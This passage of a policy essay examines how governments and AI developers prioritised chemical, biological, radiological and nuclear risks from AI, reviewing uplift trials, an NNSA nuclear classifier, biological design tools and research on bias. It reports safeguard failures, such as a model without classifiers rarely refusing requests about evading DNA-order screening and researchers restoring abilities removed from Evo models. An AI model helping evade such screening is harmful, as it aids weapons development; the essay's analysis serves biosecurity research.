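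The Shanghai researchers also tested about 20 Chinese and Western models, including some from DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that the models had become good enough to pose some CBRN risk. They found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were generally more capable and less safe. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark remarked in his newsletter, Import AI, on how closely these results matched those of Western companies.

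Neither Washington nor London asked for these documents, but American policy influenced them. The committee's framework warns that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Biden's executive order used the same four verbs in the same order, also about non-experts. The wording is too specific for the match to be a coincidence, so Beijing must have copied the American definition, much as Brussels copied the White House's July text.

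In the West, the idea that chatbots might help with biological weapons spread alongside commercial spending on the problem. In China, the idea could spread through publications alone, but getting commercial developers to spend money on the problem took more, because the Shanghai laboratory's framework did not bind DeepSeek or Z.ai, whose models were the ones people downloaded. This may change, as Xi Jinping called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI in July 2026, although he also urged developers to embrace open source in the same speech, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

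### Nuclear weapons and the limits of private testing

Biology is mostly open science, so companies and private groups can test models for biological risks without security clearances. Anthropic, for example, hired virologists through Gryphon to judge a model's answers. SecureBio received access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release in November 2026, including versions with some or all of the biological safeguards removed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that one early version, without its classifiers, rarely refused requests about evading DNA-order screening, and that an updated version OpenAI then supplied refused every such request in the test.

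Nuclear weapons are different because the knowledge that matters is secret. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. So a tester without clearance can't tell whether a model's answer is right, and an official with clearance who can tell isn't able to explain to the company what was right about it. In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI's nuclear experts could check GPT-4 against public knowledge, but not against what weapons designers know.

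Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the American nuclear arsenal, began working around this problem in April 2024. NNSA specialists tested Claude in a top-secret setting to see whether it would reveal sensitive information. The work began within the 270 days that Biden's order had given the Energy Department for such tests, so the order probably influenced it.

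The partners announced a nuclear classifier in August 2025. NNSA gave Anthropic indicators that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. This let NNSA share its judgment without revealing any secrets. Anthropic used the indicators to build a model that sorts conversations, and tested it on several hundred artificial prompts. The model sorted about 96% of them correctly, catching roughly 95% of the harmful ones and flagging none of the harmless ones. Anthropic then began running it on part of Claude's real traffic.

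The figure deserves some caution because the two partners did the testing themselves, could not publish the indicators, and used artificial prompts, which are tidier than real conversations. Even an accurate classifier removes little risk if the danger was small to begin with. A model that has never seen classified designs may have little to reveal, and an attacker would still need enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely. The work almost certainly would not exist without the state, but it is much less clear how much risk it removed.

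### CAISI and its taskforce

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. That November it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which brings together the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security, as well as hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses.

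A taskforce is needed because no single agency has all the expertise. The Energy Department's laboratories have expertise in nuclear weapons, the National Institutes of Health in pathogens, and the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, in hacking. CAISI supplies people who know how to test language models. A company could have hired some of these specialists, but not all of them at once, and not those whose knowledge is classified.

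eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* reports that OpenAI said in June 2025 that it was working with CAISI and its British counterpart to test for biological risk. The government testers added a second opinion to work that companies already had under way. CAISI is more useful when it examines models whose developers are unlikely to ask it to. Its report on GLM-5.2 is easier to trust than OpenAI's finding on Chinese models because CAISI sells no models, although it works for a government that sees China as a rival.

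CAISI is weak for an agency with this job. mattsbiodefense cites an article in Transformer that put its budget at about $15 million, said it had no authority of its own, and contrasted it with the British institute, which had more than 100 staff. According to the same account, officials excluded CAISI from decisions on exporting Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CSIS noted that the administration had proposed cutting the budgets of CAISI and its parent agency, NIST, while giving both a central part in its AI Action Plan.

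### Biological design tools

Biological design tools stayed neglected despite the attention to biology. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including frontier language models. Epoch AI looked for any documented safeguard, such as filtering dangerous outputs, limiting who can use the model, or leaving dangerous sequences out of the training data. It found one on 95% of the frontier language models and on 1.4% of the rest, which works out to about 17 of some 1,170 models.

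Only 2.5% of all the models had a documented risk assessment, and 2.3% reported tests for dangerous abilities. Most of the models in each group were frontier language models.

Epoch AI started with roughly 34,000 candidate papers and used language models to narrow them down and extract the details. Staff checked every model the software had marked as having safeguards, but reviewed only 72 models in full. The survey is therefore unlikely to include safeguards that didn't exist, but may have missed a few that did. Epoch AI also counted only safeguards that developers had documented, and did not assess whether they worked.

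The larger problem with the figure is that it includes many tools that could do little harm even in the wrong hands, such as programs that predict how a drug binds to its target. Most of the tools help to design proteins, drugs or genetic changes. An index by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, scored 57 leading tools and placed 13 in its category of greatest concern. If that share is about right, only a minority of the tools need protection, but that is still far more than the 17 or so that have any.

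Pressure on companies was poorly suited to this problem. Universities produce the vast majority of biological tools, and no university signed the White House commitments. Biden's computing threshold for biological models covered almost none of them. In *Bio x AI*, a collection of proposals that the Federation of American Scientists published soon after the order, Richard Moulange and Sophie Rose observed that the American and British governments had so far built their testing capacity around language models. They saw no public evidence that anyone had tested a biological tool for dangerous abilities, and proposed $2 million a year for a federal program to do it, plus $10 million a year for a testing facility.

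Safeguards are also harder to maintain on a tool that anyone can download. According to CSIS, the developers of the Evo models left certain viral data out of training, but other researchers restored abilities that this was meant to prevent. About 23% of the models in the survey have open weights. Many tools also derive from a few others, with 253 adapted from an existing model, including 58 from the ESM-2 family. Adding safeguards to a few base models could therefore protect many tools at once, but only if developers did so before releasing them.

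In 2026, specialists at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argued, according to a summary by mattsbiodefense, that developers should weigh a design tool's risks and benefits when they plan or fund it. Such a tool's purpose is usually known from the start, whereas a chatbot's dangerous abilities can emerge without anyone intending them. Some companies now offer design tools only through a website. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) notes that restricting access can also make it harder for outsiders to know what the tools can do.

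Attention has begun to shift toward biological data and tools. A RAND report in August 2026 proposed tiered access to the most sensitive biological data, and its lead author, Steph Guerra, said that openly shared tools and data worried her more than drug companies' proprietary ones (Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, had taken up the subject a few weeks earlier in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), because chatbots that can operate software might let less skilled people use the specialized tools. The companies can block a chatbot from helping with this, but they have no control over a scientist who downloads a tool and runs it directly.

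### Ranking the candidates for neglect

The table ranks five areas from most to least likely to have been neglected without government pressure.

| Area | Likelihood of neglect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Almost certain | Companies could not check answers against classified knowledge |
| Security of the DNA supply | High outside the large sellers | AI companies do not sell DNA, and careful sellers lose business to careless ones |
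| Biology at later entrants | Fairly high | Most wrote frameworks only when a deadline arrived, and Mistral wrote none |
| Chemical | Moderate | Companies could test it themselves, but most put biology first |
| Biology at the leading labs | Low | OpenAI and Anthropic began before any government asked |

The middle of the ranking is the least certain. Later entrants might have copied OpenAI and Anthropic within a year or two, as Magic did, and business customers might have required them to. Governments probably sped up these companies' biology work and made more of it public, but were probably not the only reason for it.

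Without government pressure, chemical weapons would probably have been neglected less than nuclear and radiological weapons, because OpenAI was already testing for chemical risks with GPT-4. Still, chemistry has received less work than biology. Anthropic tested for biology first, and SecureBio's prompts don't yet cover chemistry. Treaties and government texts kept naming chemical and biological weapons together, which may have helped chemistry stay on company lists when some companies dropped nuclear and radiological weapons.

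Nuclear testing ranks first because it would have been the most neglected, but the scarcity of bomb material would have limited the damage. Screening DNA orders probably matters more, because anyone planning an attack with a synthetic virus would need to obtain DNA, whether their help came from Claude, a downloaded Chinese model or a design tool with no safeguards.

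## Has the evidence of biological risk held up?

When governments named biological weapons as a danger of AI in 2023, nobody had published a controlled comparison between people using a chatbot and people using a search engine. Officials had OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, Gryphon's work for Anthropic, a classroom exercise and early information about a RAND experiment. The first controlled results were published in January 2024, after the White House commitments, the executive order and the Bletchley summit. There is far more evidence now, but studies of people working at a screen and studies of people working in a laboratory have reached different conclusions.

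### What the 2023 studies could show

The classroom exercise took place at MIT, in a course taught by Kevin Esvelt's group. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., 2023) describes how students without scientific training spent an hour trying to get chatbots to help them cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and gave advice on later stages. Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists credibly identify a pathogen as capable of causing a pandemic, chatbots will put it within reach of many people, including some with little laboratory experience.

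The exercise does not support such a strong conclusion. The students did no laboratory work, and no second group tried the same task with a search engine, so the exercise showed what chatbots would discuss but not how much they helped.

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), a policy paper from the same month, was more careful. It left open whether chatbots taught people about dangerous biology better than search engines did, but argued that they might, because a chatbot can combine many sources, adapt an explanation to a beginner and mention things the user would not have known to ask about. One of its examples was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult whose biological attacks failed in the 1990s. The cult's lead scientist had a doctorate in virology but may have misunderstood a basic fact about the organism he was working with, and a chatbot could have explained it.

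In November 2023, the blogger 1a3orn criticized policy papers that cited biological risk as a reason to restrict openly released models. 1a3orn found that their citations often led to other speculative papers, or to demonstrations that didn't compare a model's help with what people could find on the internet. This was a fair description of the public literature, since the MIT exercise made no such comparison and the policy paper admitted that the question was open. The gaps in the public evidence don't show that the risk was small. Some of the more careful work, such as Gryphon's repeated questioning of Claude, was mostly unpublished, so outsiders couldn't rely on it or refute it.

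### Why RAND's account of its experiment changed

RAND published an early report on its experiment in October 2023, the month of Biden's order. According to DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024), the early report said that AI "might" help someone build a biological weapon, and the final one, from January 2024, said that it probably couldn't. Between the two reports, Casagrande, whose firm had helped with the experiment, told senators that the results were mixed.

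The final report, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, explains the design. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two other teams each had the internet and one of two chatbots. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan of attack. Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the plans from 1 to 9, and the researchers combined the scores for biological and operational feasibility:

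viability = √(biological score × operational score)

Because the scores are multiplied, good logistics can't make up for unworkable biology in a plan. Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 for viability, and teams without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time if chatbots made no difference.

The separate scores probably explain the earlier, more worrying descriptions. Teams using one of the chatbots, LLM A, beat the internet-only teams on operations in three scenarios and tied in the fourth, but did worse on biology in three of the four. In one scenario, the LLM A team scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, while the internet-only team scored 3.00 and 4.25. The LLM A team's viability score was therefore √(4.50 × 1.25) = 2.37, well below the other team's √(3.00 × 4.25) = 3.57. Anyone who looked only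 at operations would have seen an advantage for AI. The October report also appeared before RAND had final scores, so it could describe the chatbots' answers but not show whether those answers improved the plans.

With 12 teams, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. A team's makeup seems to have mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. RAND added three teams with unusual backgrounds, and one of them, made up of people skilled at jailbreaking chatbots, wrote the highest-scoring plan of all 15 teams. The researchers credited the team's close reading of scientific papers, not the chatbot. But fewer experts scored that plan, and it did not go through a review that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

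None of the 15 plans was good enough to carry out, and LLM A refused many questions. Mouton and colleagues warned that they had not measured how far the models of summer 2023 were from being useful. Because the experiment covered only planning, Walsh (2024) objected in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists to RAND's statement that language models do not increase the risk of an attack.

### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

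OpenAI published a larger trial on 31 January 2024. It involved 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one college biology course. Some participants had only the internet. The others also had GPT-4, and the experts among them used a research version without the usual guardrails. Unlike RAND's teams, participants worked alone and looked for key pieces of information instead of writing a whole plan.

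OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) found that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, a gain too small to be conclusive. Walsh thought even this might be an overstatement. OpenAI acknowledged that information about biological hazards is fairly easy to find online without AI. So when governments made biological weapons a priority, the best models then available probably gave an attacker little or no help beyond what the internet already offered.

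### When models overtook the experts on tests

A year later, developers could no longer use poor test scores to argue that their models were safe. In the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio helped to create, test-takers work out what went wrong in an experiment or what to do next. The questions cover practical knowledge that is hard to find through a web search, according to TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists who took the test, even though each answered questions in their own specialty (METR, 2026).

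This result was striking, but the test measures advice, not what someone does with it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), which covers a newer model, describes the test as a measure of virology knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. The full test has 279 questions, but 172 need images, so the report's results cover only the other 107.

A more basic problem is that specialists write the test questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Jasper Götting of SecureBio has defended such tests as a cheap way to monitor models between expensive experiments. According to mattsbiodefense, he ranks them as stronger evidence than reasoning from first principles but weaker than a large laboratory study.

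SecureBio has since tested what AI agents can do, rather than what they know, by having them carry out parts of the computer work involved in assembling viral DNA. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that frontier models consistently matched or beat biologists with doctorates and coding experience on well-documented procedures. This is stronger evidence than a test of knowledge, but it covers only work done on a computer.

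### Trials at a screen

Anthropic relied partly on a small trial to assess the biological risk of Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. Each group in the trial had eight to ten contractors, hired through two recruiting companies. The Future of Life Institute listed no comparable trial for six other developers, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic also used expert red teaming, virology tasks and tests of whether the model could evade DNA order screening. It concluded from this evidence that it could not rule out significant help to people with basic technical training. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* questioned whether the tests supported the decision to add safeguards.

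Other trials found larger effects. The UK's testing body, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, reported in December 2025 that non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute also said novices in its internal studies had succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, though outsiders can't assess that finding as easily as a published trial. It cautioned that results from controlled tests might not carry over to real work, and that models still struggled with one complete design task, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

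*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared non-experts who had language models with non-experts who had only the internet on a range of computer-based biology tasks. People with models often performed at or above expert level, and the models' safeguards barely hindered them. The gaps were largest on the longer and more complex tasks, according to Scale AI's published account of the study.

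### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

None of these published comparisons required people to make anything. The nonprofit Active Site ran the only large published trial that did, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that modeled parts of the work of making a virus. Participants worked with a harmless virus and received no instruction beyond safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models. Staff judged the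 results without knowing which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. On one core task, growing human cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

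The trial probably ruled out a huge effect, but not a moderate one. The researchers designed it on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attempt harder. But a real attacker might have more time and more practice with AI. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

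The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their plan in advance.

The results surprised most of the people who had tried to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, about five times the actual figure. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%. These errors matter for judging governments' concerns about biological risk in 2023, which relied heavily on the impressions of biosecurity specialists.

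The table compares the trials by what participants had to produce.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, January 2024 | 12 teams of three | Attack plan | Slightly worse, not significant |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | 100 biologists and students | Key information | Mild gain, inconclusive |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Plan to acquire a weapon | Significant help not ruled out |
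| AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Non-experts | Laboratory protocol | Almost five times as likely to be feasible |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, February 2026 | Non-experts | Computer-based biology tasks | Often at expert level |
| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | No significant difference |

The AI models of 2023 gave people little or no help with biology tasks done on a computer, but as models improved, they came to help a lot by late 2025. As of the summer of 2025, it was not clear that they also helped people do laboratory work.

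### Whether hands-on skill is a lasting barrier

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a sceptic of the 2023 warnings, had given a reason to expect this gap in her 2014 book, *Barriers to Bioweapons*. She argues that laboratory biology depends on tacit knowledge, the skills and judgment that people learn by doing the work alongside others and can't fully write down. Even state programs with money and trained scientists struggled without it. If she is right, a chatbot that gives perfect written instructions removes only the smaller obstacle.

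Two findings from the trial support this argument. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, possibly because videos can show a technique. Participants with access to AI also became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that it was helping them.

SecureBio researchers have replied that "tacit knowledge" combines very different skills. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The researchers argue that an attacker might need only the basic skills. They point out that many people acquire these skills, including the 7,500 students who enter a yearly genetic engineering competition. But most of those students have teachers and equipped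 laboratories, which a lone attacker might lack.

The trial's results partly support both sides. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher, although the researchers had expected that task to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But fewer than 7% of each group completed all three core tasks.

A later analysis suggests that some of the failures were due to the models. SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task that began with choosing materials, a step people could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right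 method in their last attempt. Because only 12 of the 56 succeeded, the original count had made hands-on work seem to be the obstacle.

The success rate at the laboratory stage was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%), not 12 out of 56 (21%). The models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues expect a new trial to find more uplift because, they report, models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions.

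This weakens the sceptics' reading of the trial but does not overturn it. People who chose the right materials may also have been more careful in the laboratory, in which case correcting everyone else's choices would not have produced a 41% success rate. And 17 of the 29 failed even with the right materials and method. Better models should remove the errors caused by bad advice, but it is uncertain how many other errors they will remove.

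### What developers concluded about their 2026 models

No published laboratory trial of that size has tested a 2026 model, so the newest evidence comes mostly from developers. Anthropic ran two trials of its Claude Mythos Preview model, released to selected organizations that spring. In a virology trial, the control group scored 0.27 and people with a model scored as high as 0.68, according to *Section 2* of an outside summary of the company's system card. In the other trial, participants planned a catastrophic attack. *CB Threat Models*, from the same summary, reports that no plan was both much better because of the model and credible enough to carry out. The model tended to make plans too complicated and was poor at distinguishing workable ideas from unworkable ones.

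By June, Anthropic was treating Mythos 5 as able to help people make known weapons. It judged the model to be below its higher threshold, for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, it also treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known weapons. In September, Anthropic again placed its newest model, Mythos 5.1, below the higher threshold, "with some uncertainty".

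MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the September decision and objected that the decision depended heavily on tests with human experts, perhaps fewer than ten. A sample that small could easily miss a real effect or exaggerate a chance one. MCNAIR also knew of no new automated test for the higher threshold since May.

The fears of 2023 correspond to the lower threshold, and outsiders have not confirmed Anthropic's judgment that its models cross it. Forecasters who had seen Active Site's results expected only 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts are hard to reconcile with a model that can meaningfully help a novice make a weapon, unless the help lies mainly in planning or the forecasters underestimated how fast models would improve. Parry and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters have often underestimated gains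 on AI benchmarks.

Opinion within RAND has also changed, or at least divided. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which RAND published a little over a year after its reassuring experiment, argues that existing models could already guide a motivated user toward a biological weapon.

Real attacks offer little evidence either way. In October 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, warned that AI could change the biological threat but said that what he feared had not yet happened. Biological terrorism was already rare. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, or about one in 5,800, and at least half of the 36 killed nobody.

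### Evidence, foresight or the size of the harm

The public evidence in 2023 did not show that chatbots made a biological attack more likely. Casagrande and the UK government both said at the time that nobody had made the comparison needed to test this. When researchers made it a few months later, they found little or no effect. Judged by the evidence of present danger, AI developers' focus on biological weapons was premature.

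Anthropic's warning has held up better as a forecast. In July 2023, the company expected real danger in two to three years. Less than two years later, it could no longer rule out significant help from Opus 4, and by June 2026, just within the three years, it was treating Mythos 5 as able to give that help. The virology test and the British protocol results also support the direction of the forecast. But Anthropic itself decided when its forecast had come true, and the one large independent laboratory trial, run two years after the forecast, found no clear effect.

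Anticipating the risk was useful because preparing for it takes a long time. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which companies released four new frontier models. METR, in a post by one of the people who ran the trial, argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since classifiers probably take months to develop. A government that decided in 2023 to wait for proof might have received it only after a dangerous model was on sale or someone had published its weights.

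The size of the possible harm is the argument for focusing on biological risk that has depended least on the state of the evidence. Anthropic made this argument in September 2025, when it explained that it had concentrated its early tests and safeguards on biological weapons because of the potential consequences.

After the trial, the forecasters' median estimate was a 0.2% chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Before they learned the results, it was only slightly higher, at 0.3%. When they were asked to imagine a new trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If such an outbreak did $1 trillion of damage, the extra 0.4 percentage points would amount to an expected loss of $4 billion in a single year. These are guesses about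 an event with almost no precedent, and the middle half of the original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%. Even so, a small rise in the probability of such a large disaster would justify spending millions of dollars to measure it.

That reasoning supports what governments asked for in 2023 better than it supports some of the warnings they heard. The commitments, the executive order and the Bletchley guidance mostly called for testing and reporting, which weak evidence can justify because testing produces better evidence. The evidence was too weak to support the MIT group's prediction that pandemic agents would soon be within almost anyone's reach. The size of the harm alone also could not justify putting biology ahead of every other risk, since people who feared losing control of AI were describing a disaster at least as large.

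## What did the CBRN priority crowd out?

Companies may neglect a harm because nobody pays them to look for it or because the findings would embarrass them, rather than because the CBRN priority crowded it out. That priority could have reduced the public attention or research effort that other harms received, or made companies less likely to hold back a release over them, and the evidence differs for each.

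### Attention at the time of the Bletchley summit

On 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed his executive order, more than 100 organizations, campaigners and academics published an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They called the AI summit a "closed door event" that was too concerned with remote existential risks from systems whose makers wanted to shape the rules. The TUC, which represents British trade unions, organized the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories included the American union federation AFL-CIO, Amnesty International and Mozilla (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*).

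The letter's signatories wanted ministers to deal with harms people already felt, such as losing a job because of an algorithm, unfair profiling for a loan, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing. The passages the organizers publicized do not mention weapons. The letter is therefore good evidence that unions and rights groups felt shut out by the summit's narrow scope, but only indirect evidence about CBRN.

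The two sides also blamed different people. The weapons scenario involved terrorists or criminals, while the letter described harms caused by employers, lenders, police forces and public bodies. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group complained that British government bodies were already using automated decisions that exposed people to error and bias. A government that concentrates on terrorists' use of AI faces fewer questions about its own use, although there is no evidence that British officials chose their agenda for that reason.

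Two days after the letter, Vice President Kamala Harris made a similar argument from inside government, in a speech at the US embassy in London before she joined the summit. *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023) begins with cyberattacks and with biological weapons "that could endanger the lives of millions". It then turns to an older man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a father in prison because of biased facial recognition. Harris asked governments to define AI safety as covering "the full spectrum of AI risk".

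Harris also announced that ten foundations had made an initial commitment of $200 million to causes that included workers' rights and preventing discrimination. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million that year for AI and biosecurity. A joint pledge for many causes and a grant to one think tank are not directly comparable, but the figures are not evidence that donors had abandoned the other harms.

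Biden's order had separate sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, and it directed NIST to write a guide to the risks of generative AI. The guide, published in July 2024, lists twelve risks alphabetically, starting with CBRN and including bias, loss of privacy, false statements, abusive images and environmental damage.

Officials still gave the other harms a good deal of attention, but the government demanded less of AI developers on them. The order's reporting duty left out discrimination, and the NIST guide was voluntary.

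### What companies stopped publishing

The best evidence on research effort is in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six leading American universities. With the help of a language model, they classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. They divided the credit for papers with authors from several institutions.

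Strauss and colleagues judged that research on ethics and bias had faded at the companies until only universities still gave it attention. Company research had concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. They add that companies increasingly treated bias as a matter of a model's personality rather than a pattern of errors that affects some groups more than others. The pattern of errors is what matters to someone whose loan application a model has scored.

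Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words that signal harms that arise once people use a product. They found about 67 company papers (4% of the company total) and 217 university papers (6%). The table shows six of their eight subjects, with shares calculated from totals of 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers.

| Subject | Company papers | Share | University papers | Share |
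|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| False statements and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |

Companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers to false statements and coding errors, which paying customers notice, as universities did. They devoted a third as large a share to misinformation, which usually harms people other than their customers. Commercial interest explains that pattern better than a preoccupation with weapons does. Companies and universities devoted the same share to persuasion and flattery, although no government had asked the universities to test for anything.

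Strauss and colleagues attribute the decline of bias research to commercial incentives and a school of thought that puts existential risk first, not to governments or the CBRN focus. The second explanation overlaps with the CBRN focus, because people who worried about existential risk also paid for much of the early policy work on AI and biology. If this account is right, the rise of weapons testing and the decline of bias research may share a cause, without one having produced the other.

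None of the study's eight subjects is weapons, so it can't show whether weapons research grew as bias research shrank. It also leaves out system cards, the reports on testing that companies publish with new models, which contain most of what companies disclose about both weapons and child safety. Its keyword search will miss papers that use other words. Some of the decline may also reflect secrecy, since the companies published less research of every kind in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. Papers on safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' research papers, compared with 12% of the universities'.

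### Bias loses its place in government testing

Governments chose between weapons and bias more openly. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. At the time of the Bletchley summit, the institute's remit had ranged from bias and misinformation to loss of control. The new remit centered on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

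This is the clearest case of officials keeping weapons as a priority and dropping bias in a single decision, but one harm to children gained attention as a result. The institute set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, and the team's work included AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Once officials described that harm as a crime, it fitted the work of a security agency, unlike discrimination by an employer's software.

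The timing also suggests a political motive. The change came days after Vice President Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, and Britain had reason to want good relations with the new administration. The Trump administration was openly hostile to bias work. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it asked CAISI to test models for national security risks and told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk management framework.

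American policy in 2025 is weak evidence that the CBRN priority crowded out research on bias. The administration objected to that research and would have cut it even if no one had worried about biological weapons. The weapons work lasted because politicians of both parties supported it, while bias had become a partisan subject. The British decision is stronger evidence, because the UK government presented the narrower remit as a way to concentrate on the most serious risks.

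### Which hazards can hold up a release

A harm can get plenty of attention and research without affecting whether a model goes on sale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) shows which hazards can affect that decision at one leading company.

OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that might reach "Critical" also needs them during development. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, and it did so in cybersecurity. OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, monitored its use inside the company, and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. It also created alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it.

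For other harms, OpenAI reports scores. The table sorts the main hazards in the card.

| Hazard | What OpenAI reports | Does its framework set a level that can hold back release? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked capability | Yes |
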